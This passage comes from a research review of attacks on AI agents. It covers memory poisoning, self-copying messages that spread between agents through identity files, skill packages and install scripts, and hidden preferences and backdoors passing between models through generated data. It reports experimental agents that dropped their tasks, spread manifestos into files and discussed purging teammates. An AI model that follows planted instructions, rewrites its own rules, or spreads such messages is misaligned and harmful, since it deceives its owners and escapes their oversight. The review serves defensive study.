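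That experiment used only one pair of patients and searched memory in an unusually simple way, by comparing texts letter by letter. The protection also weakened when the agent retrieved more entries for each question. With ten entries instead of three, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 38% of the time. The memory held only ten entries at that point, six true and four from the attacker, so the agent was probably retrieving all of them.

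The two studies' results may differ because the subject of the true entries matters more than their number. Dong and colleagues chose harmless questions unrelated to the targeted patient or product, while Sunil and colleagues included true entries about the targeted patient. They argue that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison. That may be true for a patient whom staff ask about every day, but a newly admitted patient would have no earlier entries, however large the memory. A false entry would then have nothing to compete with, like a web page in a data void.

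*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test of a full memory. It compared five memory systems, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. Each memory first took in about 48 harmless conversations. The agent then worked through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and came across one planted text during the first task. The researchers had refined the wording of this text separately for each memory system.

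| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which it acted on the text | Task series affected at least once | Correct answers about the earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38% | 4.7% | 31% | 77% |
| Graphiti | 5% | 1.5% | 13% | 70% |
| Letta | 8% | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| Mem0 | 19% | 2.6% | 22% | 64% |
| Memora | 44% | 5.3% | 45% | 75% |

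Every system did better when its memory already held earlier conversations, but this fully protected only Letta, which keeps a small core memory that is always in the model's context. When Letta started empty, the planted text got into this core memory, and the agent still acted on it in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing entries influence what Letta moves into its core memory. If so, a new user's assistant is at greater risk than one that has been in use for months.

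Even a low rate of 5% per task matters, because an assistant does many tasks. With Memora, the agent acted on the planted text at least once in almost half of the series. An attacker may need only one success, such as a wrongly forwarded invoice.

Planted text also multiplied within the memory. When an agent acts on a false entry, it may save a record of what it did that repeats the same instruction. In tests with related tasks and no earlier conversations, such copies appeared in 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted text, depending on the memory system. An owner who deletes the original entry may therefore leave working copies behind. Messages that spread from one agent to another can use memory in the same way.

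### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to scan text before the agent reads it. Dash and colleagues tested four programs designed to detect prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Another, CommandSans, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 45%. If an inbox received 1,000 harmless emails and ten poisoned ones, PromptArmor would catch about seven of the ten and raise ten false alarms, while CommandSans would catch about five and raise 450. Retraining CommandSans on memory attacks cut its false alarm rate to 9%, but it still missed 39% of the attacks.

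PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 42.5% for attacks without obvious instructions, such as false facts and invented records. This is hard to fix with a better scanner because a false newsletter about pelorvane can look exactly like a true one. Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to flag anything risky. On one set of hospital records, it caught 123 of 135 attacks but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions, which would make the assistant nearly useless.

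Sunil and colleagues instead checked each entry before the agent saved it. Their program gave the entry a trust score, based partly on a model's assessment, and rejected entries with low scores. It also lowered each saved entry's score over time so that the entry would eventually expire. With GPT-4o-mini doing the checking, the program rejected all 23 entries it checked, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, all with perfect scores, although 54 of them were poisoned. The program could even compare the agent's answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a working hospital system could not do.

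Expiry made no difference in either run. One memory was empty, and in a simulated check of the other, no entry's score had fallen far enough to exclude it. Expiry may still help against an old attack whose author is no longer active, but it also discards true entries, and an attacker who can still reach the agent can plant the claim again.

The MemGhost paper recommends asking users to confirm sensitive entries before the agent saves them, but it didn't test this. Nobody is there to ask during a scheduled inbox check, and people who have to approve every entry may soon do so without reading. The paper did test having the user ask for a report of what the agent checked and did, along with the summary. The attack's success against GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw fell from 75% to 1.8%, almost entirely because the agent revealed what it had done. It still saved the false claim in 67.9% of cases, and the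 claim still affected a later session in 48.2%, so the user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Sonnet 4.6 revealed less, and the attack on it succeeded 23.2% of the time.

Source labels would let an agent give less weight to a note from a stranger's email. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from, but they did not measure how well this works. In their benchmark, agents saved many planted claims even when a label marked the text as untrusted, which suggests that labels may not help much. However, that label was only in the context, where the model could ignore it. If software recorded the source itself, it could refuse to save certain kinds of entry from outside text, whatever the model decided. The owner could also search entries by source after an attack. But when text arrives through a "Summarize with AI" button, the software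 might record the user as the source.

Developers can also make agents save and retrieve less, though the agents may then miss useful information. OpenClaw's caution probably explains much of its advantage over Hermes in MPBench, but Dash and colleagues didn't measure how much useful information it failed to save. In MemoryDojo, A-MEM and Memora gave the most correct answers about earlier conversations when their memory was full, and they were also the two systems in which planted text affected the most tasks. A system that is good at finding old notes will tend to find the false ones too, but five systems are too few to establish a rule, and Graphiti remembered fairly well with much less harm.

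## Messages that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next

A false entry in an agent's memory normally misleads only the people who use that agent. It can reach many more people if it also leads the agent to send it to other agents, which save it and pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call an idea or goal that spreads this way a mind virus.

### The life cycle of a self-copying message

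Suppose a clinic, a pharmacy and an insurer each run an agent, and the agents message one another about prescriptions. Somebody sends the clinic's agent a message claiming that pelorvane is safe with wine and asking every agent that handles prescriptions to save this and tell its contacts. The message then goes through four steps:

1. The clinic's agent *reads* it, since reading messages is part of its job.
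2. The agent *stores* it in a file, word for word or in its own version.
3. The agent *wakes* for a new session with an empty context, and the file brings the message back.
4. The agent *passes it on* to the pharmacy's agent, where the cycle starts again.

The second step preserves the message after the session ends, and the third happens automatically if the software loads that file every time it starts.

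Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, write much the same cycle as three events in order:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

W(f) is the step that writes an outsider's text to a file f, R(f) is the step that later loads that file into the model's context, and A is a risky action, such as messaging another agent. ≺ means "comes before". The agent has permission for each step, so checking permissions does not reveal a problem. Zha and Wang argue that reading can be more dangerous than writing, because hostile text in a file does nothing until a model reads it.

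### How many contacts a message needs

Epidemiologists use a simple calculation to judge whether a disease will spread, and it works for messages too. The infection rate, p, is the share of encounters in which an agent takes up the message and is set to pass it on. If an infected agent meets c uninfected agents before somebody cleans it up, the expected number of new infections is

R = p × c

The message tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1. It therefore needs more than 1/p contacts per infected agent to spread.

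Papadopoulos and colleagues measured an infection rate of 55% when the spreading agent kept the message in its start-up identity file and 17% when it kept the message in an ordinary file. To keep spreading, a message in the identity file requires more than about 1.8 contacts per infected agent (1/0.55), and one in an ordinary file requires more than about 5.9 (1/0.17). If every infected agent met four others, R, the average number of new infections each one causes, would be 2.2 with the identity file and 0.68 with an ordinary file. Starting from one infected agent, the fifth round would then bring an average of about 52 new infections with the identity file and 0.15 with an ordinary file.

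Even when R is above 1, an outbreak can die out early by chance, especially while only one or two agents have the message. Growth slows later because more contacts are with agents that already have it. An infection rate measured in one setting may not hold in another, so it matters how the researchers got these figures.

### A team of six coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues first studied a team of six agents working on a shared software project. The agents took tasks from a common queue, worked in the same files and could send each other private messages. Each agent had its own memory file and 30 turns. One agent was infected from the start by instructions that gave it an ideology to spread, and it could only send messages.

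The ideologies were whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans. To find instructions that spread well, the researchers had the language model Kimi K2.5 rewrite them over several generations and kept the versions that infected the most agents. They used Kimi because Claude models refused the task.

Just before the end, the software warned the agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to save what mattered to them. A judge model then read each memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning the notes clearly advocated the ideology. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript and questioning the agents afterwards, but found the results noisy.

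This strict test measures conversion more than repetition. In the whale experiment, an agent that retold a whale story and passed it on scored 1. A false claim about pelorvane could therefore spread through the whole team without any agent counting as infected. The test also depends on agents using their memory. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed immune to the AI welfare message mainly because it failed to save anything to memory.

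The harmless ideologies spread in most of the models tested. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. The ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

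Some of the converted Gemini agents dropped their tasks and wrote programs to insert their manifesto into other files. They also discussed isolating or "purging" teammates who hadn't joined. More serious steps were rare, and an agent tried to send a command over the network in only one of 20 trials.

Much of this spread came directly from the first agent, which could keep messaging everyone. When the researchers let it contact only one teammate, which then had to convince the rest, far fewer agents adopted the ideology. Spread within a small team where all the agents can message each other is therefore weak evidence that a message can travel through a long chain of agents.

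### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested this. Two agents met and could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the infected agent's context and paired it with a new agent, so the message survived only if it had been saved in a file. The researchers call each step a hop. They ran a fixed number of conversations per hop, divided evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The infection rate for each hop was the share of new agents infected.

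Each agent had its own computer environment, with an empty memory file and an identity file modelled on OpenClaw's. The identity file described the agent's character and goals, and the software added it to the model's instructions each time the agent started. The agents could edit both files.

Most of the measurements come from four messages that each instructed agents to take an action. The actions were creating a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marked people's files, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. An agent counted as infected if a judge model found the message's content in the agent's files, along with instructions likely to make the agent spread the message the next time it ran.

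All four messages spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and their infection rates stayed roughly constant after a small drop at the second hop. But these messages had been chosen through a long selection process. A fifth message, meant to leak secrets, never spread on Haiku despite several attempts to produce a working version. The 55% rate therefore applies to messages that had already been optimised and were tested on agents that mostly had no other task.

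### Why the identity file makes such a difference

The message was in the identity file in 88% of the infected agents and only in other files in the remaining 12%. The researchers also recorded why attempts failed.

| Where the spreading agent had the message | Infection succeeded | Spreader didn't pass it on | Recipient didn't take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (identity file with nothing else in it) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
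| Identity file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap between 55% and 17% comes from how often the spreading agent tried to pass the message on. An agent with the message in its identity file started up with it among its own instructions and tried about 77% of the time. An agent with the message elsewhere had to open the file, notice the request and decide to follow it, and it tried only about 32% of the time. The success rate of those attempts differed less, with the recipient taking up the message in about 71% of them in the first case and 55% in the second.

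The file where an agent saved the message may not fully explain whether the agent passed it on, because the agents chose the file themselves. An agent that was reluctant to rewrite its identity may have saved the message in an ordinary file, and been just as reluctant to pass it on later. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to place the same message in different files at random.

Zha and Wang seem to contradict this finding. They examined three agent programs, which they don't name because the makers are still fixing the flaws, and found 31 files or similar stores that carry text back into the model's context. Five added text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that include an agent's identity. The other 26 added it to the user prompt, where a person's requests normally appear. They report that agents obeyed planted text more often when it arrived in the user prompt,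 for instance from a list of scheduled tasks, than through an identity file.

The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared a file that the software always loads with files that it doesn't, while Zha and Wang compared two places where loaded text can end up. Together, the results suggest that automatic loading matters most, and that agents may more readily obey loaded text that looks like a request from the user. The second conclusion is less certain because Zha and Wang give the rates only as "high" and "lower".

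Scheduled tasks also help an attacker because many agents wake at regular intervals to check for work, and an agent that finds the message in its task list can send it on without anyone prompting it. In Zha and Wang's tests, messages passed along chains of three agents this way, both within each program and from one program to another. Their speed depended mainly on how often the agents woke.

### How the content changes on the way

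Agents tend to change a message when they pass it on, as people do with stories. When Papadopoulos and colleagues put ideologies from the coding team into the chain, two failed at the first new agent. Three others lasted ten hops, but the agents at the end showed little of the original belief when questioned.

The researchers then bred new versions in the chain itself, scoring them on whether both the message and the belief survived. Some kept most of their content, while in others the content faded but the infection rate stayed the same. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the importance of the Linux systems that the agents ran on.

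There were two main causes. Agents often added the message to their existing identity file instead of replacing the file, which mixed the ideology with the file's advice to be helpful and resourceful. They also reworded the message, usually into a form that the next agent would accept more easily. "Pelorvane is safe with wine" could change in the same way into "always check what pelorvane interacts with", which is good advice and just as easy to pass on.

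An attacker can limit the drift by asking for an exact copy. The selection process produced such requests without anyone suggesting them, and all the action messages worked this way. Some still changed over a 20-hop test because agents occasionally edited the text before saving it. For two of the messages, some of the surviving new versions infected agents more often than the originals did. Successful changes included softer wording and a growing list of the agents that had carried the message. This is a small demonstration of natural selection in an artificial setting, where the researchers deleted every file except the identity file between hops.

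Many of the messages also shared an odd style, with talk of consciousness, resonance, protocols and agents as "nodes" in a network. Selection mostly did not make this style more common, though it should have if the style helped messages spread. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of newly written messages and 99% of those that had survived selection, while talk of resonance fell from 29% to 22%. The style seems to come largely from the models that wrote the messages. Removing it weakened most of the harmful ideologies but made little consistent difference to the action messages. A filter for mystical language would therefore miss some of the messages that do the most practical damage.

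### Which agents catch and pass on a message

Harmful ideologies spread less well than harmless ones in both experiments, and none of the harmful ones spread on Claude Haiku 4.5. This is expected if safety training works, since an agent has to accept a harmful goal before it can promote it. But an attacker can disguise a harmful action as a sensible one. Haiku passed on the file-deletion message, which described the deletion as tidying up after a previous user. Agents were more careful with the installation script, and some inspected it before running it.

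Susceptibility varied widely between models, and more capable models weren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in the chain. Even when the researchers put the message into its identity file, it deleted the message and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its identity file was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as Haiku. The researchers bred the messages mainly on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so messages bred on another model might work better against that model.

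The agent's setup and workload also affected how easily messages spread. Agents with an empty identity file were infected more easily than agents with the default one. Agents with coding tasks spread the messages less, mostly because they focused on the work and lost track of the messages. Giving an agent a vivid personality didn't protect it, and one that talked like a pirate installed the unknown software while keeping up the persona. The two-agent chain, in which idle agents start up connected to an unfamiliar agent, therefore favours the attacker.

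In these experiments a message died out unless it clearly told agents to pass it on. A bare false claim about pelorvane would probably not get far by this route, although agents may repeat it in the course of their work, which the chain didn't measure. (Models can also pass on traits through text that shows no sign of them.)

### Letting software do the copying

A message that relies on persuasion only spreads if every agent is persuaded to save it and repeats it accurately. An attacker can use ordinary software for part of this work, because it copies text exactly and doesn't evaluate what the text says.

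The best-known early example is Morris II, which Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described in 2024 and named after a 1988 computer worm. It attacked email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve old messages when they write new ones. The software stored the hostile email word for word and later gave it to the model, and instructions in the email led the model to copy them into its reply. The assistant did not have to adopt a belief or decide to save anything. Zhang, Wei and colleagues, who present their own attack as an advance on Morris II in *AgentWorm* (2026), say that the earlier attack lasted only as long as the software kept retrieving that email.

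AgentWorm, first released in March 2026 as ClawWorm, targets OpenClaw. It gets an agent to write the message into the file that holds the agent's operating rules, which OpenClaw loads at every start. The researchers tried three ways for an infected agent to deliver the text: sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill package (an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace), and typing out the text directly.

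The experiment consisted of 2,250 trials on five models. A trial succeeded only if the new agent saved the message, carried out a planted command after a restart and then included the message in a routine reply. The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on Minimax-M2.5. The infected agent could make up to three attempts of eight turns each. On DeepSeek V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after all three.

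| How the text travels | Success rate over five models | Average length of chain (at most five hops) | Success rate per hop in the chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| Skill package | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| Typed out by the agent | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

In the chain results, the message weakened when agents typed it out, and an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague. Software copying prevents this because a link or a package delivers the same text at the fifth hop as at the first. The chains apparently ran on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant of the five, so other models would probably produce shorter chains.

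Agents still had to be persuaded to open the page or install the package, but persuading them had become easier because installing add-ons is routine for agents. In one of their own tests, Papadopoulos and colleagues used an installation script that overwrote the agent's identity file. Any agent that ran the script was fully infected, whether or not it had found the message convincing.

Zhang and colleagues use the same spread calculation as above. Assuming five contacts per agent per cycle, they get 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi K2.5. They project that among 40,000 agents, about 95% or more would end up infected if owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and between 37% and 58% would if owners cleaned up half.

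These projections are much less reliable than the trials. The researchers assumed the five contacts rather than measuring them, and their success rates come from quiet test channels with no human bystanders and no other conversation. They acknowledge that real spread would be slower. The projections also depend heavily on the number of contacts. In the researchers' model, the message dies out with one contact per cycle, an average success rate and half the infected agents cleaned up each cycle.

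### Warnings and isolation

Papadopoulos and colleagues almost completely stopped the action messages from spreading by adding a paragraph to the agent's identity file. The paragraph explained that some messages are designed to spread themselves, and told the agent to refuse any request that it was also asked to pass on. The researchers then evolved more than 150 new versions over 15 generations, testing them on warned Haiku agents, and none got past the first recipient. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to clean its own identity file.

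Zhang and colleagues found written warnings much less effective. They collected security advice that OpenClaw users published and tested three levels of it on four models. General advice to be careful cut the attack success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule to treat outside text as data cut it to 53%. With the strictest rule, which barred agents from changing their own files in response to instructions in messages, web pages or skills, the rate was still 37%.

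The wording may explain part of the difference. The first warning describes a request to pass the message on, which a self-copying message can hardly work without, while the others describe suspicious sources and actions. The attacks and models also differed. A skill package can place its text among the agent's own rules, so the model may give it the same weight as the warning. Nobody has yet tested the first warning against AgentWorm, so relying on it for agents that install add-ons would be risky.

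Restrictions outside the model are more dependable, as long as they block the right step. When Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running unapproved commands, the planted commands failed every time, but 75% of agents still saved the message and 70% passed it on. An owner would see no damage and have no reason to investigate.

OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose files disappear when the session ends, and no message survived a restart there. An agent in such a sandbox presumably can't keep legitimate changes to its rules either, which may be one reason people leave it off. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub enabled the sandbox, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

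Zha and Wang found a similar trade-off with permissions. An agent that couldn't send messages kept the hostile text but didn't spread it, and an agent that couldn't write files spread it but forgot it later. Only removing both abilities stopped both problems, but few owners would want an agent that can't send messages or write files.

Zha and Wang propose tracking the text instead. Their system marks a file as tainted when outside text has influenced it, and won't load that file into the model's context while the agent can take risky actions. It also limits what the agent can do right after reading an outside message. They prove that no message can complete the cycle under these rules, assuming that the software detects every relevant file read and that nothing loses its mark without an outside check. A working agent bases most of what it writes on something it has read, so much of its writing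 would end up marked. Zha and Wang say that the system didn't disrupt ordinary work in their tests, but they give no measurements.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Before looking for self-copying messages in the wild, Papadopoulos and colleagues built an imitation social network for agents. They filled it with posts from six agents that had talked there at length, and put a hostile post at the top. For the post to spread, a new agent had to read it, save it, lose its context and then write a post that infected the next agent. No message spread this way, even when the agents had empty identity files or the request was harmless.

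Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts competed for their attention. The agents that were infected wrote vague, philosophical versions of the message that infected no others. The researchers had some success only when they used the script that overwrites the identity file. With that script, Gemini 3 Flash agents infected the next agent about 60% of the time, GPT-5.4 agents about 5% of the time, and Haiku agents never.

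The researchers found a similar pattern on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. They took a collection of posts up to 18 March 2026, removed a large spam campaign and searched the remaining 700,000 or so for language about spreading messages or rewriting identities. A model then picked out about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that looked like attempts to start a mind virus.

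The most prominent self-copying message asked agents to post in a particular forum, save the request in their memory and repeat it in every later post. Seven accounts posting at regular intervals, probably under one person's control, wrote most of the posts that at first made it seem to be spreading. A few other agents did as the message asked, but they stopped when the seven accounts did, so the message had spread at most one step, from those accounts to the agents that read their posts.

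A mock religion called Crustafarianism did slightly better. Its installation command overwrote an agent's identity and memory files, and other agents kept posting about the religion for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But fewer than ten posts by other agents included the command, and the religion was also popular with people, who may have told their agents to join in.

This search could find only messages whose aim was explicit and that agents repeated in public. It would have missed any message that an agent saved without posting or sent on through a private channel. The evidence is enough to conclude that no large outbreak was visible on Moltbook, but it provides little information about company networks, which outsiders can't inspect.

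Attackers may also have the most to gain in company networks. On a public site, anyone who wants agents to read a message can post it many times, so it doesn't need to copy itself. In a small team with shared files, capturing one agent may be enough. But in a large company, only a few agents may read outside email, and those that can make payments or change software may be several steps removed from them. A self-copying message could be the only way to reach them. Zha and Wang demonstrated a short version of this, in which an agent with few permissions infected one that could run any command. Once such a message is widespread, the company may have to clean most of its agents at the same time, or those it misses will reinfect the rest.

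## Text written by one model that shapes the next

Models also influence one another through training, without exchanging messages. A chatbot's answer posted on the web can end up in a later model's training data. Developers also use one model to produce training data directly for another. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models now write synthetic training data, filter pretraining corpora, label preferred answers and judge other models' outputs.

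Text written by one model can affect a later model in several ways. Errors and omissions can build up from one generation to the next. A model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. A person or an AI system can also write text to change how later models behave.

### How much of the web AI writes

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl saved in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. The detector also flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, when hardly anyone wrote with AI, so around one percentage point of the 10% may be false positives. Among pages from early 2026, it flagged 9.4% on .com sites, 4.6% on .org sites and about 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

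Many pages in the sample are older than ChatGPT. Among those published since its release, the share was over a third. But Bestvater's team at the Pew Research Center could date only the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date in their code, and these may not be typical.

The share is higher still among articles. The company Graphite checked 55,400 English-language articles and listicles, and AI had written most of the text in about half of the new ones since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). That share has stopped rising and is far below an earlier forecast. In 2022, Europol, the EU's police agency, reported a forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

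The figure for all pages matters more for training than the figure for new pages, because a crawl collects both old and new ones. But nearly all pages on a recent subject, such as a new medicine, are new.

### Losing the rare cases

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to how errors build up when models train on text from earlier models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises their result as a gradual loss of information about the real data, which researchers call model collapse. In the simplest version, the first model trains on real data, and each later model trains only on the previous model's text.

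Suppose there are 100 articles about pelorvane, and one of them reports a rare liver reaction. A model trains on them and learns to mention the reaction in 1% of its articles. It then writes 100 new articles, and the next model trains on those alone. If each article has a chance p of mentioning the reaction and the model writes n articles, the chance that none of them mentions it is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

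Once that happens, the reaction is gone for good, because the next model has nothing to learn it from. The chance that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Random sampling alone causes this loss, without any false statements in the data. The average over many such chains would not reveal it, because that average stays at 1% as the reaction becomes more common in some of the chains where it survives.

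A fact that appears in the same share of articles is less likely to be lost from a bigger corpus. If ten of 1,000 articles mention the reaction, the chance of losing it in one round is only about 0.004%. But a fact that appears in only one of them is in as much danger as before. A corpus of any size contains some facts rare enough to disappear.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof about a model that fits a bell curve to data, draws new data from that curve, and fits another curve to that new data. As these steps repeat many times, the curve narrows to a single point.

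### Whether real data prevents collapse

Developers can keep the original articles. If every training set keeps the first 100 articles about pelorvane and adds the new ones, at least one article always mentions the liver reaction. After nine rounds, that would be at worst one article in 1,000, but it would still be there to learn from.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested this with models of several sizes and designs. The models tended towards collapse when each generation's synthetic data replaced the real data, but not when the synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data.

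Other research is less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites a finding that the accumulating approach still produces a worse model than training on real data alone, because synthetic text makes up a growing share of the total. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* describes a decline that continues until the models are useless, and *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse as the loss of all information about the original data. Keeping the real data can prevent these extreme outcomes but still leave a model somewhat worse than it would otherwise have been.

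Across the web as a whole, AI text seems to be adding to human writing more than replacing it, since old pages mostly stay online and only a tenth of all pages show signs of AI authorship. The danger is greater for subjects with no older human writing. If pelorvane went on sale last year, AI systems may have written a large part of the text about it, often by summarising the same leaflet.

When models rewrite pages, they may drop a true warning that only a few of those pages carry. This helps someone who plants a false claim, because less text is left to contradict it. The false claim itself often survives rewriting, as about two-thirds of Graf and colleagues' planted brand preferences did.

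### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love an animal, such as the owl, and then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything besides numbers. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student had the same base model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it named the owl more often than it had before the fine-tuning.

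Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They used about 25,800 number lists and compared ways of training the student. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, whose rank limits how many kinds of change it can make. The student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student.

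Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded from results like these that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, it was strongest at middling ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at middling ranks to using the same learning rate for every rank. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the preference best. With 500,000 number lists, full fine-tuning also passed it on strongly, so the effect doesn't require LoRA.

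Nief's team also found that the preference depends on the system prompt, and that result still stands. They trained one student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using Qwen's standard system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The prompt works rather like a backdoor's trigger, and a tester who leaves it out could miss the preference.

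Direct questions can miss it for another reason. Many of Feng's students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when answering everyday requests.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors and learned skills can also pass from teacher to student. In one experiment, researchers taught a model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The copy got better at counting letters but remained far less accurate than its teacher. A control copy, trained on the original model's answers, stayed at the original accuracy of about 27%.

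### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Under suitable conditions, when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher, even if the outputs aren't about the trait.

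A simplified case shows the reasoning. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its love of owls. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

δ = ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, multiply this change by the teacher's own:

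Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is a square, so it can't be negative. The student either moves partly in the teacher's direction or, if the outputs already match, doesn't move. This holds whether the prompt is about numbers or owls. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher in many ways unrelated to owls, so the argument no longer applies. Even with the same starting weights, the argument gives only the direction of a small step, not how much of the trait the student will pick up.

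*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) looks for the trait in the models' internal activity. An instruction to love cats shifts this activity in a consistent direction, and the student learned a similar shift from the teacher's numbers. When the researchers added the student's shift to an untrained model, it began to favour cats. When they removed the shift from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, students learned almost nothing. The researchers argue that the same shift affects number lists differently in different models, so a student from another model family can't recover it from the teacher's lists.

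Some of the signal lies in simple number frequencies. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four larger OLMo models.

### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. *Beyond Owls* reports a similar result. A student built on another company's model, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control.

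Tang and colleagues searched more widely, with thousands of training runs on small models, and did find some transfer. They counted the runs in which a student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how much the probability rose in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
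|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it usually doesn't, and it is much weaker when it does. The medians exclude runs in which the student failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect.

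This makes hidden preferences unlikely to spread through the open web. AI-written pages come from many different models, and a new model pretrained from scratch starts with different weights from all of them. The risk is greater when many developers adapt the same freely available model and train on one another's outputs. An attacker could offer them a useful dataset written by a biased copy of that model, and a filter that looks for suspicious words would miss the bias.

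Ordinary prose carries preferences between different models more easily than numbers do. In Feng and colleagues' phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model that favours the United Kingdom, for example, answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. The preference still reached student models from other model families. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the answers, which people and language models could often identify by reading them.

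An attacker may not need to write anything. In another method that Feng's team studied, the attacker only selects preference-training data from existing pairs of answers. The attacker scores each pair by how much telling a model that it loves owls increases its preference for the higher-ranked answer, then keeps the pairs with the highest scores. A student model trained on these pairs can acquire the preference for owls, even though other people wrote and ranked every answer for honest reasons.

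### Hidden preferences among working agents

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a similar bias can spread through conversation, without any training. They first looked for numbers that a model associates with an animal. For each number from 000 to 999, they told the model to love that number and measured how much more likely it became to name a given animal, such as a lion. They kept the ten most effective numbers for each animal.

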